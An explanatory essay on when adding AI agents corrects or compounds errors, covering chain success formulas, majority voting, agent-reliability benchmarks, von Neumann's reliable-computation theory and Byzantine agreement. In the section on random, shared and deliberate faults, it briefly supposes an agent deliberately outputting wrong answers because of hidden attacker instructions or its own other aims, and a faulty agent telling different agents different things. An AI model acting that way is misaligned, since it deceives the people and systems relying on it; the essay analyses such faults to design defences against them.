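# When adding AI agents corrects errors and when it compounds them

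## How errors build up in chains of AI agents

An AI agent is a running instance of a language model given a role or task, usually with tools such as a web browser, a code interpreter or access to a company's records. A multi-agent system is two or more agents whose outputs feed into one another or into a rule that combines them. People build these systems partly for speed and partly because some jobs are too long for one model to keep track of. Many also hope that several agents will make fewer mistakes than one, but whether they do depends a good deal on where the extra agents are placed in the system.

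An extra agent can be a step in a sequence, where each agent takes the previous one's output as its input. For example, one agent collects figures, the next analyses them, and another writes the summary. An extra agent can also be a replica, which does the same step as another agent separately so that a vote can pick between their answers. Or it can be a verifier, which accepts or rejects an answer it did not produce. Most real systems mix these roles, often under an orchestrator, an agent that assigns subtasks and merges the results.

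### The chain formula

Call p the per-step success rate: the probability that one agent gets one step right, given correct input. Suppose the final result is right only if every step is right, and that success at one step has no bearing on the next. Then the probabilities multiply. Two steps succeed with probability p × p, three with p × p × p, and a chain of s steps with

success = p^s

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without error only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without error is also 37%. The results match because, when error rates are small, the chance of an error-free run depends almost entirely on the expected number of errors. That number is one in both cases, which gives about a 37% chance (1/e) of no errors.

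In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to find the number of steps at which success drops to a chosen level q, which is ln(q)/ln(p). For q = 50%, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. They draw the optimistic conclusion that once a model is good, a tiny improvement in accuracy per step lets it complete much longer tasks.

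The formula shows how reliable each agent must be for splitting a job to help. If one agent gets the whole job right 80% of the time, ten agents in sequence must each succeed about 97.8% of the time to match that. Splitting can still help, since smaller pieces are often easier, but they have to be a lot easier.

### Two out of three

Suppose three replicas attempt the same step, each independently right with probability p, and the system keeps the answer that at least two of them return. All three are right with probability p³, and exactly two with probability 3p²(1 − p), so the vote succeeds with probability 3p² − 2p³. If p is 0.9, the vote is right with probability 0.972, which cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. If p is 0.4, the vote is right with probability 0.352, which is worse than one replica alone. The break-even point is one half, at least when there are only two possible answers.

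This calculation leaves out failures of the combining rule itself. If the rule fails on more than about 7.4% of tasks, the gain from 0.9 to 0.972 is lost. A few lines of code that count identical answers will hardly ever fail that often, but an agent that merges three long reports into one might.

Where the vote goes also makes a large difference. In the 100-step chain at 99% per step, if three replicas each run the whole chain, the chance that at least two finish correctly is 30%, lower than the 37% for a single replica. If the three replicas instead vote at every step, which takes the same three agents' worth of work, the chain succeeds 97% of the time.

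### Do errors really multiply?

The chain formula assumes that errors are independent, that every error is fatal and that no error is noticed along the way. None of these assumptions is strictly true of language models, and departures from them can make a chain either more or less reliable than the formula predicts.

The best-known evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, compared agents' success with the time people need for the same tasks. They gave each model a 50% horizon, which is the human working time at which it succeeds half the time. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, pointed out that a constant hazard, meaning a fixed chance of failure for each minute of human work, fits these data about as well as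 METR's own curve. This is the chain formula with minutes in place of steps, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Under this model, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would therefore be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

A constant hazard rate never fit the data perfectly. Kwa and colleagues put the 80% horizons at a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizons, shorter than the third that Ord's constant rate implies. In January 2026, Hamilton refitted the data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter that lets the hazard rate rise or fall as a task goes on, and found that it fell for every model. Ord accepted this and withdrew the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. If Hamilton were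 right, it would be good news for long chains, because an agent that got through the early steps would be less likely to fail at each later one.

But that conclusion doesn't follow from the data, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose half of all one-hour tasks are easy (90% success) and half are hard (10%), and that the hazard within each task is constant. Average success at one hour is 50%. At two hours it is 81% on the easy tasks and 1% on the hard ones, which averages 41%, well above the 25% that squaring predicts. The hazard seems to fall even though it is constant within every task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves like METR's are always compatible with a rising hazard within tasks and, unless they fall steeply, with a constant one too. Zhao then compared repeated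 runs of the same tasks. If tasks differ a lot in difficulty, two runs of one task will tend to succeed or fail together, and the amount of agreement shows how much of the apparent fall comes from the mix of tasks. Zhao found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in METR's older data release, the estimates point to a rising hazard, though in the newer release this disappears when only tasks with directly timed human attempts are counted. The apparent rise may also just reflect difficulty growing faster than human working time. A constant hazard remains usable as a rough baseline, but the evidence doesn't support relying on agents to become less likely to fail as they work through a task.

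Sinha and colleagues tested the same question experimentally. They gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each of a set of common words, then gave them one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even for the best in that test, Qwen3-32B, fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made. Larger models coped better with length alone but were still prone to this "self-conditioning".

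Models that reason at length before answering kept their accuracy whatever the history contained, and removing the history helped the other models. Majority voting only slightly increased the length of task that models could complete. The benefit of removing the history supports using multi-agent systems in which a fresh agent takes each step and sees only the current state. Each agent then doesn't see earlier mistakes that it might imitate, but it still inherits any wrong total in the state it receives.

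Broader tests of agents give conflicting results on the direction of the error. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 runs, Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. From that rate, the chain formula predicts 33% success on tasks about four times as long, but the model succeeded on 22%. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that per-step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last. Later steps may be harder, so neither result isolates the effect of earlier mistakes the way the running-total experiment does. Performance still declines with length in newer models. On *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write code for working 3D scenes, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was roughly a fifth of its score on short sequences, although its score fell much less when it ran inside OpenAI's Codex tool.

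*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite departure. It tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 dependent requests to simulated web services, and the 20-part chains succeeded 33 percentage points more often than the product of the separate success rates would predict. Some of this gap arose because agents were evidently reaching the goal without doing all 20 parts. On the 20-part chains that at least one model could pass, successful runs took a median of 14 calls. On those same chains, 77% of failing runs had brought the simulated system to the correct final state and went wrong only in delivering the answer.

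So errors may bunch at a few decisive points, which is the main theoretical objection to the chain formula. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, make the case for the individual tokens (word fragments) that a model writes. They replace the single error rate with two:

success ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Here k of the n tokens are decisive and have error rate e_key, and the rest have a much lower rate, e_non. The paper cites work that puts the decisive share at around 5% to 10%.

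Concentrating errors in a few steps doesn't by itself make a long chain more reliable. A chain with five decisive steps that each succeed 82% of the time, and 95 others that never fail, also has a 37% chance of success. The optimism depends entirely on a further hypothesis, that the number of decisive steps, k, grows more slowly than the total number of steps, n. If a 200-step job still has only five decisive steps, its chance of success stays at 37%, where the plain formula gives 13%. Arbuzov and colleagues concede that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, and their argument is about tokens, so it may not carry over to an agent's steps. If it does hold for agents, though, the designer of a 100-step chain could put replicas and verifiers on the five decisive steps and leave the other 95 alone.

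The remaining assumption is that nobody notices errors. If agents catch and repair nine errors in ten, a step that succeeds 99% of the time effectively succeeds 99.9% of the time, and the 100-step chain's success rate rises from 37% to 90%. Agents do recover from some errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites figures for SWE-agent, an early coding agent, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, and 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. But a failed edit produces an error message. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival game for agents, most agents eventually got past errors that the game flagged and did much worse when nothing prompted them. Silent errors are also hard to find afterwards. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested whether six strong models could find the step where a long run went wrong. On software engineering runs,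 two of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.5, picked the exact step less than 20% of the time. The errors that break chains are therefore probably the ones that produce no warning.

### Random, shared and deliberate faults

The two-out-of-three vote rests on independence too, and there the consequences are sharper. It helps to separate faults by their cause.

A random fault varies from run to run, as when an agent misreads a digit on one run but not the next. A shared fault affects several replicas at once because they have the same model, training data, prompt or misleading input. A deliberate fault is a wrong output that an agent produces on purpose, either because an attacker hid instructions in something it read or because the model is pursuing some other aim.

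Suppose three replicas decide by majority vote, and each would be right 90% of the time. If their faults are random and independent, the vote is right 97.2% of the time. If their faults are fully shared, all three fail on the same tasks, so the vote is right 90% of the time and uses three times the compute of a single agent. If one replica deliberately votes for a wrong answer every time, the other two must both be right, which happens 81% of the time, compared with 90% for a single honest agent.

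Using replicas from different companies does not guarantee that their errors are independent. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models' judgements with those of people in published psychology experiments, found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which come from different companies, tend to do well and badly on the same experiments.

### Accuracy and reliability

An agent's average score doesn't show which of these faults it is prone to. Suppose two agents both score 90% on a benchmark. One has a 90% chance of solving each task, while the other always solves the same nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth. Taking a majority vote over three independent runs raises the first agent's score to 97.2% but leaves the second's at 90%.

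Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a measure that separates the two. They run each task several times, take the success rate r on that task, compute (2r − 1)², and average over tasks. The first agent scores 0.64 and the second scores 1. An agent that always fails would also score 1, so the score measures consistency rather than correctness. It does indicate how much of the error repeated attempts could remove.

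The gap between accuracy and reliability is clearest on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, arranged in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models scored 96% to 98% on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and across the variants, they averaged 86%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five got at least one correct answer in every family. The exam uses only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved reading an image, so these figures shouldn't be used in the chain formula for other kinds of task, such as office work. Still, a chain depends on consistent answers, and a 97% average on single tries is a poor guide to how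 consistent a model is.

Models differ even more on harder work. In tests by Wan and colleagues, 19 models scored within seven points of each other on solving a task in at least one of five attempts, but their scores for solving it in all five differed by up to 44 points.

Consistency is one of four dimensions of reliability that Rabanser and colleagues adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. Robustness is how well performance holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions. Predictability is whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety is how often an agent breaks rules and how bad the consequences are. They use twelve metrics to measure the four dimensions, but leave safety out of the overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. Across 15 models released over two years, accuracy rose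 considerably but overall reliability improved only a little.

Rabanser and colleagues found that most of the models handled tool failures and changed data formats well, but many had trouble when the same request was worded differently. This matters in a multi-agent system, where another agent often writes the request and may word it differently on every run. The researchers tested only natural variation and accidental faults, so their scores don't show how an agent behaves when another agent deliberately feeds it false information.

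## The theory of reliable computation from unreliable parts

Voting after every step made the 100-step chain far more reliable, but that result assumes the vote itself never goes wrong. If the part that corrects errors is as unreliable as the parts it corrects, correction may not help at all. John von Neumann worked out when it does help in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952, published 1956), and much of the later theory refines his answer.

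Von Neumann had vacuum tubes and nerve cells in mind. The parts in his model are gates, devices that read a yes or a no from each of a few input wires and put a yes or a no on an output wire. Every gate gives the wrong output with the same probability e, regardless of its inputs and of what the other gates do.

Without correction, the output of such a machine gradually stops depending on the input. Take a loop that stores a single yes or no by copying it over and over. If each copy flips the value with probability e, the chance that the value is still right after s copies is

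½ + ½(1 − 2e)^s

When e is 1%, the bit has a 57% chance of being correct after 100 copies. The chain formula gives only 37% because it doesn't count cases where a second flip undoes the first. But 57% is hardly better than a coin toss, and after 300 copies the loop holds no usable information.

### Why the limit is one in six

The simplest device for correcting errors is a majority gate, which reads three wires and outputs the value that at least two of them carry. Suppose the three wires should all carry the same value and each is wrong, independently, with probability x. As in the two-out-of-three vote, at least two are wrong with probability 3x² − 2x³. The gate's output is then wrong in two cases: the majority is wrong and the gate works, or the majority is right and the gate fails. Adding these up gives

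new x = e + (1 − 2e)(3x² − 2x³)

The outputs can feed into another layer of majority gates, and that layer's outputs into another. If e is 1% and the wires start out wrong 20% of the time, the error rate falls to 11.2%, 4.4%, 1.6% and 1.1% over four layers, then settles near 1.03%. With the same wires and e at 20%, the error rate rises to 26%, 30% and 33% over three layers and continues toward 50%.

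To find where the process settles, set the new x equal to the old one. One solution is always x = ½. Dividing it out leaves a quadratic equation with the solutions

x = ½(1 ± √((1 − 6e)/(1 − 2e)))

The square root is real only if e is at most 1/6, and the two solutions merge with ½ when e is exactly 1/6. Below that limit, the smaller solution is stable, so wires that start out better than a coin toss move towards it and stay there. That solution is 0.0103 for e = 0.01 and 0.146 for e = 0.1. At or above 1/6, each added layer pushes the wires closer to a coin toss.

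At e = 0.1 the wires settle at an error rate of 14.6%, which is higher than the 10% error rate of a single gate. Correction keeps the rate at 14.6% however long the computation runs. Just under the limit, at e = 0.15, the wires settle at 31%, so even a stable rate isn't much use. *Computing with Noise* (Mozeika, Saad and Raymond, 2018) treats this limit as a phase transition like those in physics and finds that the number of layers needed to settle grows as e approaches the limit.

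### Bundles of wires

A layer of majority gates that only repeats a value doesn't compute anything, so von Neumann had to build correction into a machine that does. His first design makes three copies of the network at every step and takes the majority of their outputs. His proof that this works holds only for e below 0.0073, far less than 1/6, because a gate that is computing something often has inputs that are meant to differ, and then a single wrong input can spoil its output. The design also triples the number of gates for each extra step of depth. A calculation 160 gates deep would need about 2 × 10^76 times as many gates, which he noted was more than the supposed number of electrons in the universe.

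His second design, which he called multiplexing, is the one that lasted. It takes a network that would give the right answer if every gate worked perfectly and changes it as follows.

Each wire becomes a bundle of N wires that should all carry the same value, and each gate becomes N gates. The first gate reads the first wire of every input bundle and writes the first wire of the output bundle, the second gate uses the second wires, and so on. A bundle counts as a yes if nearly all its wires carry yes, as a no if nearly none do, and as a malfunction otherwise.

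Errors still build up as bundles pass through these gates. If two input bundles each have 10% of their wires wrong, the bad wires mostly feed different gates, and about 19% of the output wires can be wrong. So von Neumann inserted a restoring stage after each computing stage, only to remove errors. It splits every wire into three, shuffles all the branches and feeds them to N majority gates. By the same formula as before, if 19% of the incoming wires are wrong, 9.5% of the outgoing wires will be wrong, plus whatever errors the majority gates add.

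After the shuffle, each majority gate reads three different wires, whose errors arose separately. Without it, the three branches of one wire would all enter the same gate, which would compare a value with two copies of itself and correct nothing.

For his numerical estimates, von Neumann switched from majority gates to NAND gates, which output no only if both inputs are yes. He found it best to count a bundle as a yes above 93% and as a no below 7%. With those levels, e has to be below about 1.07%. For e = 0.5%, he gave these figures:

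| Wires per bundle | Probability that one operation fails |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻² |
| 2,000 | 2.6 × 10⁻³ |
| 3,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 25,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ |

Michael Godfrey, who edited the lectures in 2010, recalculated the column and got failure rates up to five times higher, which changes the bundle sizes very little. Von Neumann's example was a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating every five microseconds, that should run for eight hours between errors. It would need bundles of 14,000 wires, and bundles of 17,500 would make it about 1,600 times more reliable. He considered bundles this large impractical with the technology of the time but did not rule them out for nerve cells.

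### The last gate

A machine that gives its answer on a single wire is wrong at least as often as the gate that drives that wire, because that gate errs with probability e even when all its inputs are right. Multiplexing avoids this by leaving the answer on a bundle of wires, but the limit then applies to whatever reads the bundle. Similarly, if a final agent writes up the results and gets 2% of them wrong, the system can't be right more than 98% of the time unless that agent's mistakes cancel earlier ones.

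*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) measures how voting affects failure rates in language models. In one of its two task domains, GPT-5-mini failed none of 70 tasks, Gemini-2.5-Flash failed 7 of 69 and Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed 30 of 70, while a vote among the three failed one of 70. From the models' separate results across both domains, the paper calculates that a vote would fail on 3.5% to 6.1% of tasks with a perfect vote counter, and on 8.3% to 10.8% with a counter that fails on 5% of tasks. The range for GPT-5-mini alone is 0.05% to 3.6%, so the vote protects against the weakest model but isn't clearly better than using the strongest.

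### How much error is tolerable

Later proofs restrict how far better gates or wiring could raise von Neumann's limit. Most of the exact results are for formulas, which in this literature means circuits where each gate's output goes to only one other gate. Pippenger (1988), in *Reliable computation by formulas in the presence of noise*, proved that there is a limit whatever gates are available. For gates with k inputs, it is at most ½ − 1/(2k), or 33% for three inputs. According to Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, Feder showed in 1989 that Pippenger's bound holds for circuits of any shape, and William Evans and Leonard Schulman tightened it in 1999 to ½ − 1/(2√k), which is 21% for three inputs.

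*Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) explains in detail how to derive the tighter bound by following information through the circuit. A gate with error e passes on at most a fraction (1 − 2e)² of the information that reaches it about any input, so after d gates in a row, at most (1 − 2e)^(2d) is left. Extra paths can make up for this loss, but with k inputs per gate there are at most k^d paths of that length. If k(1 − 2e)² is less than one, the number of paths grows more slowly than the information along each path shrinks, and a deep circuit's output carries almost no information about its inputs. Setting k(1 − 2e)² equal to one gives the bound.

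For formulas with three-input gates, Hajek and Weller, in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, settled the question in 1991. The limit is exactly 1/6, so nothing does better than von Neumann's majority gates. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, found the exact limit for every odd number of inputs:

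½ − 2^(k−2) / (k × C(k−1, (k−1)/2))

C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. The formula gives 16.7% for three inputs, 23.3% for five and 27.1% for seven, and it approaches 50% as the number of inputs grows. For two inputs, Unger proved a limit of about 8.9%.

Larger votes therefore tolerate worse parts, but a gate that needs every input to be right tolerates less error as it gains inputs. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (Norton, 2026) gives computer-checked bounds on how much random flipping a network can tolerate when every unit is replicated many times. The network keeps working if the flip rate is below about 0.18/k, where k is the largest number of inputs to any unit. Above 0.5/k, a unit that should output yes when any of its k inputs is yes almost certainly fails. With ten inputs, those rates are 1.8% and 5%.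 An agent that merges ten reports, any one of which can spoil the result, is more like this unit than like a majority gate.

Which gates are unreliable also matters. *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity* (2018) considers formulas built from AND gates and XOR gates, which output yes when their two inputs differ. If the AND gates fail more than 1/6 of the time, reliable computation is impossible even when the XOR gates are almost perfect. The XOR gates can't correct the AND gates' errors because an error in one input always flips an XOR gate's output.

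Oestereich and Galvão (2018), in *Reliable computation from contextual correlations*, point out that if the majority gates used for correction have an error rate below their limit, the gates that do the computing only have to be right more than half the time. This suggests that a designer with one very reliable part should use it for correction.

### How many copies

In multiplexing, the number of copies grows only logarithmically with the size of the computation. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2024) credits von Neumann with the argument and Dobrushin and Ortyukov (1977) with the rigorous proof.

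With a perfect vote counter, a much longer chain of steps needs only a few more replicas. Suppose each replica gets a step right 99% of the time, independently. With five replicas voting at every step, a 1,000-step chain succeeds 99% of the time. With nine, a million-step chain succeeds 98.8% of the time, because each extra pair of replicas makes a wrong majority roughly 30 times less likely. Von Neumann's design needed thousands of wires because it had no perfect counter. Its restoring gates failed as often as the gates they corrected, and the gate failure rate he assumed, 0.5%, was already about half the maximum the design could tolerate.

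### Correction without shuffling

Von Neumann's shuffle needs wires that can connect any two points in the machine. Researchers later asked whether parts that communicate only with their neighbours could also correct errors. The usual model is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell repeatedly updates its state based on the states of the cells around it. Stored information decays in such a grid, as it does elsewhere, so the machine must actively maintain it (Gács, 1986).

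In a single row of cells, taking the majority of a cell and its two neighbours doesn't work. Sooner or later chance produces a run of, say, ten wrong cells, and the vote can only act at the two ends of the run, which drift back and forth at random. Andrei Toom found a two-dimensional rule that does work, in which each cell takes the majority of itself and its northern and eastern neighbours. Because the rule is asymmetric, it shrinks any patch of errors from one side at a steady speed. *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (Gács, 2023) describes how Gács and John Reif used this rule in 1988 to build a reliable three-dimensional automaton that can perform any computation. Gács's own one-dimensional design from 1986 also works, but it is extremely complicated.

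These results allow some correlation between faults, but not a fault that hits everything at once. Toom's condition is that for any m chosen places and times, the probability that all m are faulty is at most e^m. Suppose ten replicas all fail together on 1% of tasks and never fail otherwise. The condition then holds only if e is at least 63%, because 0.63^10 is about 1%. That is far too much noise for correction to work, even though each replica is right 99% of the time.

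### Conversations over a noisy line

Information flows one way in a circuit, but when two agents talk to each other, every message depends on all the earlier ones, so one misheard message early on can make the rest of the conversation useless. The obvious remedy is to repeat each message until an error is very unlikely, which again multiplies the number of messages by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the conversation's original length.

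In work published between 1992 and 1996, Schulman showed that if a line flips each bit with some fixed probability below one half, two parties can carry out a conversation of T bits by sending only a constant multiple of T bits, with a chance of failure that shrinks exponentially as T grows. He used what he called a tree code, in which each transmitted symbol depends on everything its sender has sent before. If the receiver has misunderstood something, later symbols fail to match the mistaken history, and the mismatch eventually becomes obvious. The two parties then resume from the last point on which they agree, so each error wastes only a limited number of messages.

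Schulman's theorem protects messages in transit and assumes that both parties always compute their next message correctly. With AI agents, software usually delivers the messages intact, but the agents themselves make mistakes. Going back to the last point of agreement could still help, provided something reveals the mistake.

*Formulas Resilient to Short-Circuit Errors* (Kalai, Lewko and Rao, 2012) extends the idea from communication to computation. The paper shows how to convert a balanced formula of depth d into one of depth 4d + 10t that still gives the right answer if up to t AND gates and t OR gates fail on every path from input to output, even if an adversary picks the gates. However, a failed gate in this model can only pass on one of its own inputs. A faulty agent can output anything and can tell different receivers different things, which computer scientists call a Byzantine fault.

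### More than yes or no

Most agents output words or numbers, and the nearest formal work is by Tan and colleagues, who let each wire carry one of q symbols. A failed gate outputs one of the q − 1 wrong symbols with equal probability. The restoring gate takes a plurality vote of its inputs and breaks ties in favor of whichever tied symbol comes first.

As the number of inputs grows, the tolerable error rate approaches (q − 1)/q, where q is the number of symbols. This is the error rate of random guessing, and with 100 symbols it is 99%. The limit is so high because wrong answers scatter widely, so the right answer can win with a small share of the votes. The advantage of having more symbols disappears with only three inputs. For that case, Tan and colleagues guarantee recovery for error rates up to (q − 1)/(q(q + 1)) when q is prime, which is 16.7% for two or three symbols and 13.3% for five.

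This guarantee covers wires that start out barely better than guesswork, but a higher e is tolerable when most wires start out right. If there are so many symbols that two wrong answers never match, a layer of three-input votes turns a share c of right wires into (1 − e)(c + c² − c³). Repeated layers can then hold the share at a stable high value for any e below 20%.

How much voting helps agents depends on whether their wrong answers differ. When 40% of replicas give the right answer, a large plurality vote will almost always be right if the other 60% are spread thinly over many wrong answers, but almost always wrong if 45% of all replicas give the same wrong answer.

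### From gates to agents

In the agent version of the construction, an agent doing one step replaces each gate, and the outputs of several replicas of that agent replace each bundle. A vote between steps replaces the restoring stage. If ordinary code counts the votes, the count is practically error-free, so the system needs no shuffle and can give the winning answer to every replica of the next step. For yes-or-no outputs, the limit on each replica's error rate then rises from 1/6 to 1/2. The MAKER system follows this plan, voting after every step of a puzzle with more than a million steps.

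A verifier can replace the vote. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a version of von Neumann's threshold that depends on the quality of the verifier instead of the quality of the gates. It measures that quality by a likelihood ratio, the chance that the verifier accepts a right answer divided by the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the ratio is three, and an answer that had even odds of being right has odds of three to one after passing. If the ratio is one, passing doesn't change the odds.

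Without a restoring stage, losses add up as they do in the loop that copies a single value. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (Rong He, 2026) models a tree of agents in which the lowest agents gather findings and each agent above summarises what it receives. To estimate how much survives one summary, the paper uses 16,082 cases where a research agent received search results and wrote its next turn. When a search returned a single result, the next turn mentioned it 57% of the time. Annotated records of 1,012 multi-agent runs also suggested that about one brief in sixteen sends the receiving agent off target. Combining the two, the paper estimates that each extra tier keeps about 54% of the findings, so four tiers deliver 15% of what one agent reading everything would.

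These figures probably overstate the loss. Some of the search results must have been worth ignoring, and He counts an off-target brief as a total loss even though the agent may still have returned something useful. The extra tiers also help, because the top agent reads fewer items and so has fewer chances to pick up a lasting error. But a finding that one tier drops is permanently lost unless another agent reports it separately.

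Von Neumann himself doubted some of his assumptions. He called a constant, independent error rate unrealistic, since a part's failures may depend on its inputs, its history and its surroundings. He also warned that a network with feedback can store a mistake and go on repeating it, which is close to what Sinha and colleagues observed when models saw their own earlier errors. Applied to agents, the theory rests on five assumptions:

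1. Outputs can be compared for equality. Two numbers either match or they don't, but two ten-page reports will almost never match word for word. A language model that judges whether they agree is one more part with its own error rate.

2. Replicas err independently, or at least come close enough to meet Toom's condition.

3. Every step, and not just the average one, is below the threshold. Suppose replicas get 99 yes-or-no steps right 99% of the time and one step right 40% of the time. The average is 98.4%, but with five replicas voting at each step the chain succeeds only 32% of the time, and with 25 replicas only 15%.

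4. The decomposition into steps is known and correct. Von Neumann started from a network that would give the right answer if every gate worked. If the plan itself is wrong, replicas that carry out each step perfectly will agree on a wrong result.

5. Correction happens between steps, and its own error is small. A vote held only at the end made the 100-step chain less reliable than a single agent. If a correcting agent introduces a fatal error at 5% of steps, the chain succeeds less than 1% of the time, however good the other agents are.

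## The theory of agreement when some parts send false messages

The agent version of von Neumann's design needs one program to count the replicas' votes and send the same winner to every replica of the next step. Some systems have no program that everyone can trust to do this, for instance when agents run on different companies' machines and message each other directly. Each agent then has to count the votes itself, and a faulty agent can send different votes to different agents.

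Engineers at SRI International ran into this problem in the 1970s while designing SIFT, a fault-tolerant computer for aircraft control. According to *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980), they first assumed that simple majority votes would keep the processors' clocks and sensor readings consistent.

Voting isn't enough. Suppose three processors each reset their clock to the median of all three readings. A's clock shows 10:00 and B's shows 10:02. The third processor, C, is faulty and reports 9:58 to A but 10:04 to B. The median is 10:00 for A and 10:02 for B, so neither clock moves, and A and B stay two minutes apart however often they repeat the exchange.

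### Three generals and four

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, retold this as a story. Generals of the Byzantine army have surrounded a city and can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends his lieutenants an order to attack or retreat. Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors who may send anything to anyone. The loyal generals need a procedure that guarantees two things:

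1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

A procedure that solves this problem also makes voting safe. Each general takes a turn as commander to send out his own vote, so all the loyal generals get the same list of votes and count it the same way.

Three generals can't guarantee agreement if one may be a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 claims that his own order was to retreat. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 has to attack. But Lieutenant 1 would hear the same messages if the commander were the liar, so he has to attack in that case too. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat whenever the commander tells him to. A traitorous commander can therefore order one to attack and the other to retreat, and both will obey. Pease and colleagues proved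 that exchanging more messages can't solve this problem, no matter how many are sent.

Four generals can reach agreement in two rounds. The commander sends his order to the three lieutenants, and then each lieutenant tells the other two what he received. Each lieutenant now has three reports of the order and follows the majority, or retreats if there is none.

| Traitor | Lieutenant 1's reports | Lieutenant 2's reports | Lieutenant 3's reports |
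|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 3, who claims the order was to retreat | attack, attack, retreat: attacks | attack, attack, retreat: attacks | (traitor) |
| Commander, who orders 1 and 3 to attack and 2 to retreat | attack, retreat, attack: attacks | attack, retreat, attack: attacks | attack, retreat, attack: attacks |

When the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and pass on what they heard. They therefore hold the same three reports and make the same decision, whatever the commander sent.

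In general, coping with f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals. Six generals can't cope with two traitors, for example, because if they could, three generals could cope with one, which is impossible. Each of the three would play the parts of two of the six, so one traitor would control only two parts. The same argument works for any f.

The number of messages grows quickly, because the procedure takes f + 1 rounds and each round multiplies them. Sending one order takes 9 messages with four generals, and 156 with seven generals and up to two traitors, although generals can bundle messages. Settling for rough agreement doesn't lower the bound. Lamport and colleagues showed that there must still be at least 3f + 1 generals even if they only need to attack within ten minutes of each other and of the time a loyal commander sets.

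### Signed messages

Three generals fail because a traitor can misreport what another general told him. If all the generals sign their messages and nobody can forge a signature or alter a signed message, three are enough. The lieutenants can detect a commander who sends conflicting orders by exchanging their signed copies. Both then hold the same two orders and can apply the same rule, such as retreating whenever orders conflict. With signatures, the loyal generals can agree on an order however many traitors there are.

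Traitors can still vote when messages are signed. If the generals decide by majority, the loyal ones must outnumber the f traitors, which takes 2f + 1 generals in total. Lamport gives this figure in his later note on the 1980 paper.

For AI agents, a shared log that nobody can edit has much the same effect as signed messages, since an agent can't tell two others different things if both read the same entry. But a signature or log entry only proves who wrote a message, so the message can still be false.

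### Slow messages

Agreement protocols have two goals. Safety means that no two correct parties decide differently. Liveness means that every correct party eventually decides. Each is easy to achieve alone. A system that never decides anything is safe, and one where every party immediately decides on its own opinion is live.

The generals' procedure assumes that a general can tell when a message is missing, which requires a limit on how long messages take. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that without such a limit, no deterministic protocol can guarantee both that the parties never decide differently (safety) and that they eventually decide (liveness). This holds even if nobody lies, every message arrives eventually and at most one party stops working. The others cannot tell whether a silent party has stopped or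 is just slow. If they wait for it, they may wait forever, and if they go ahead without it, it may still be running and may decide differently.

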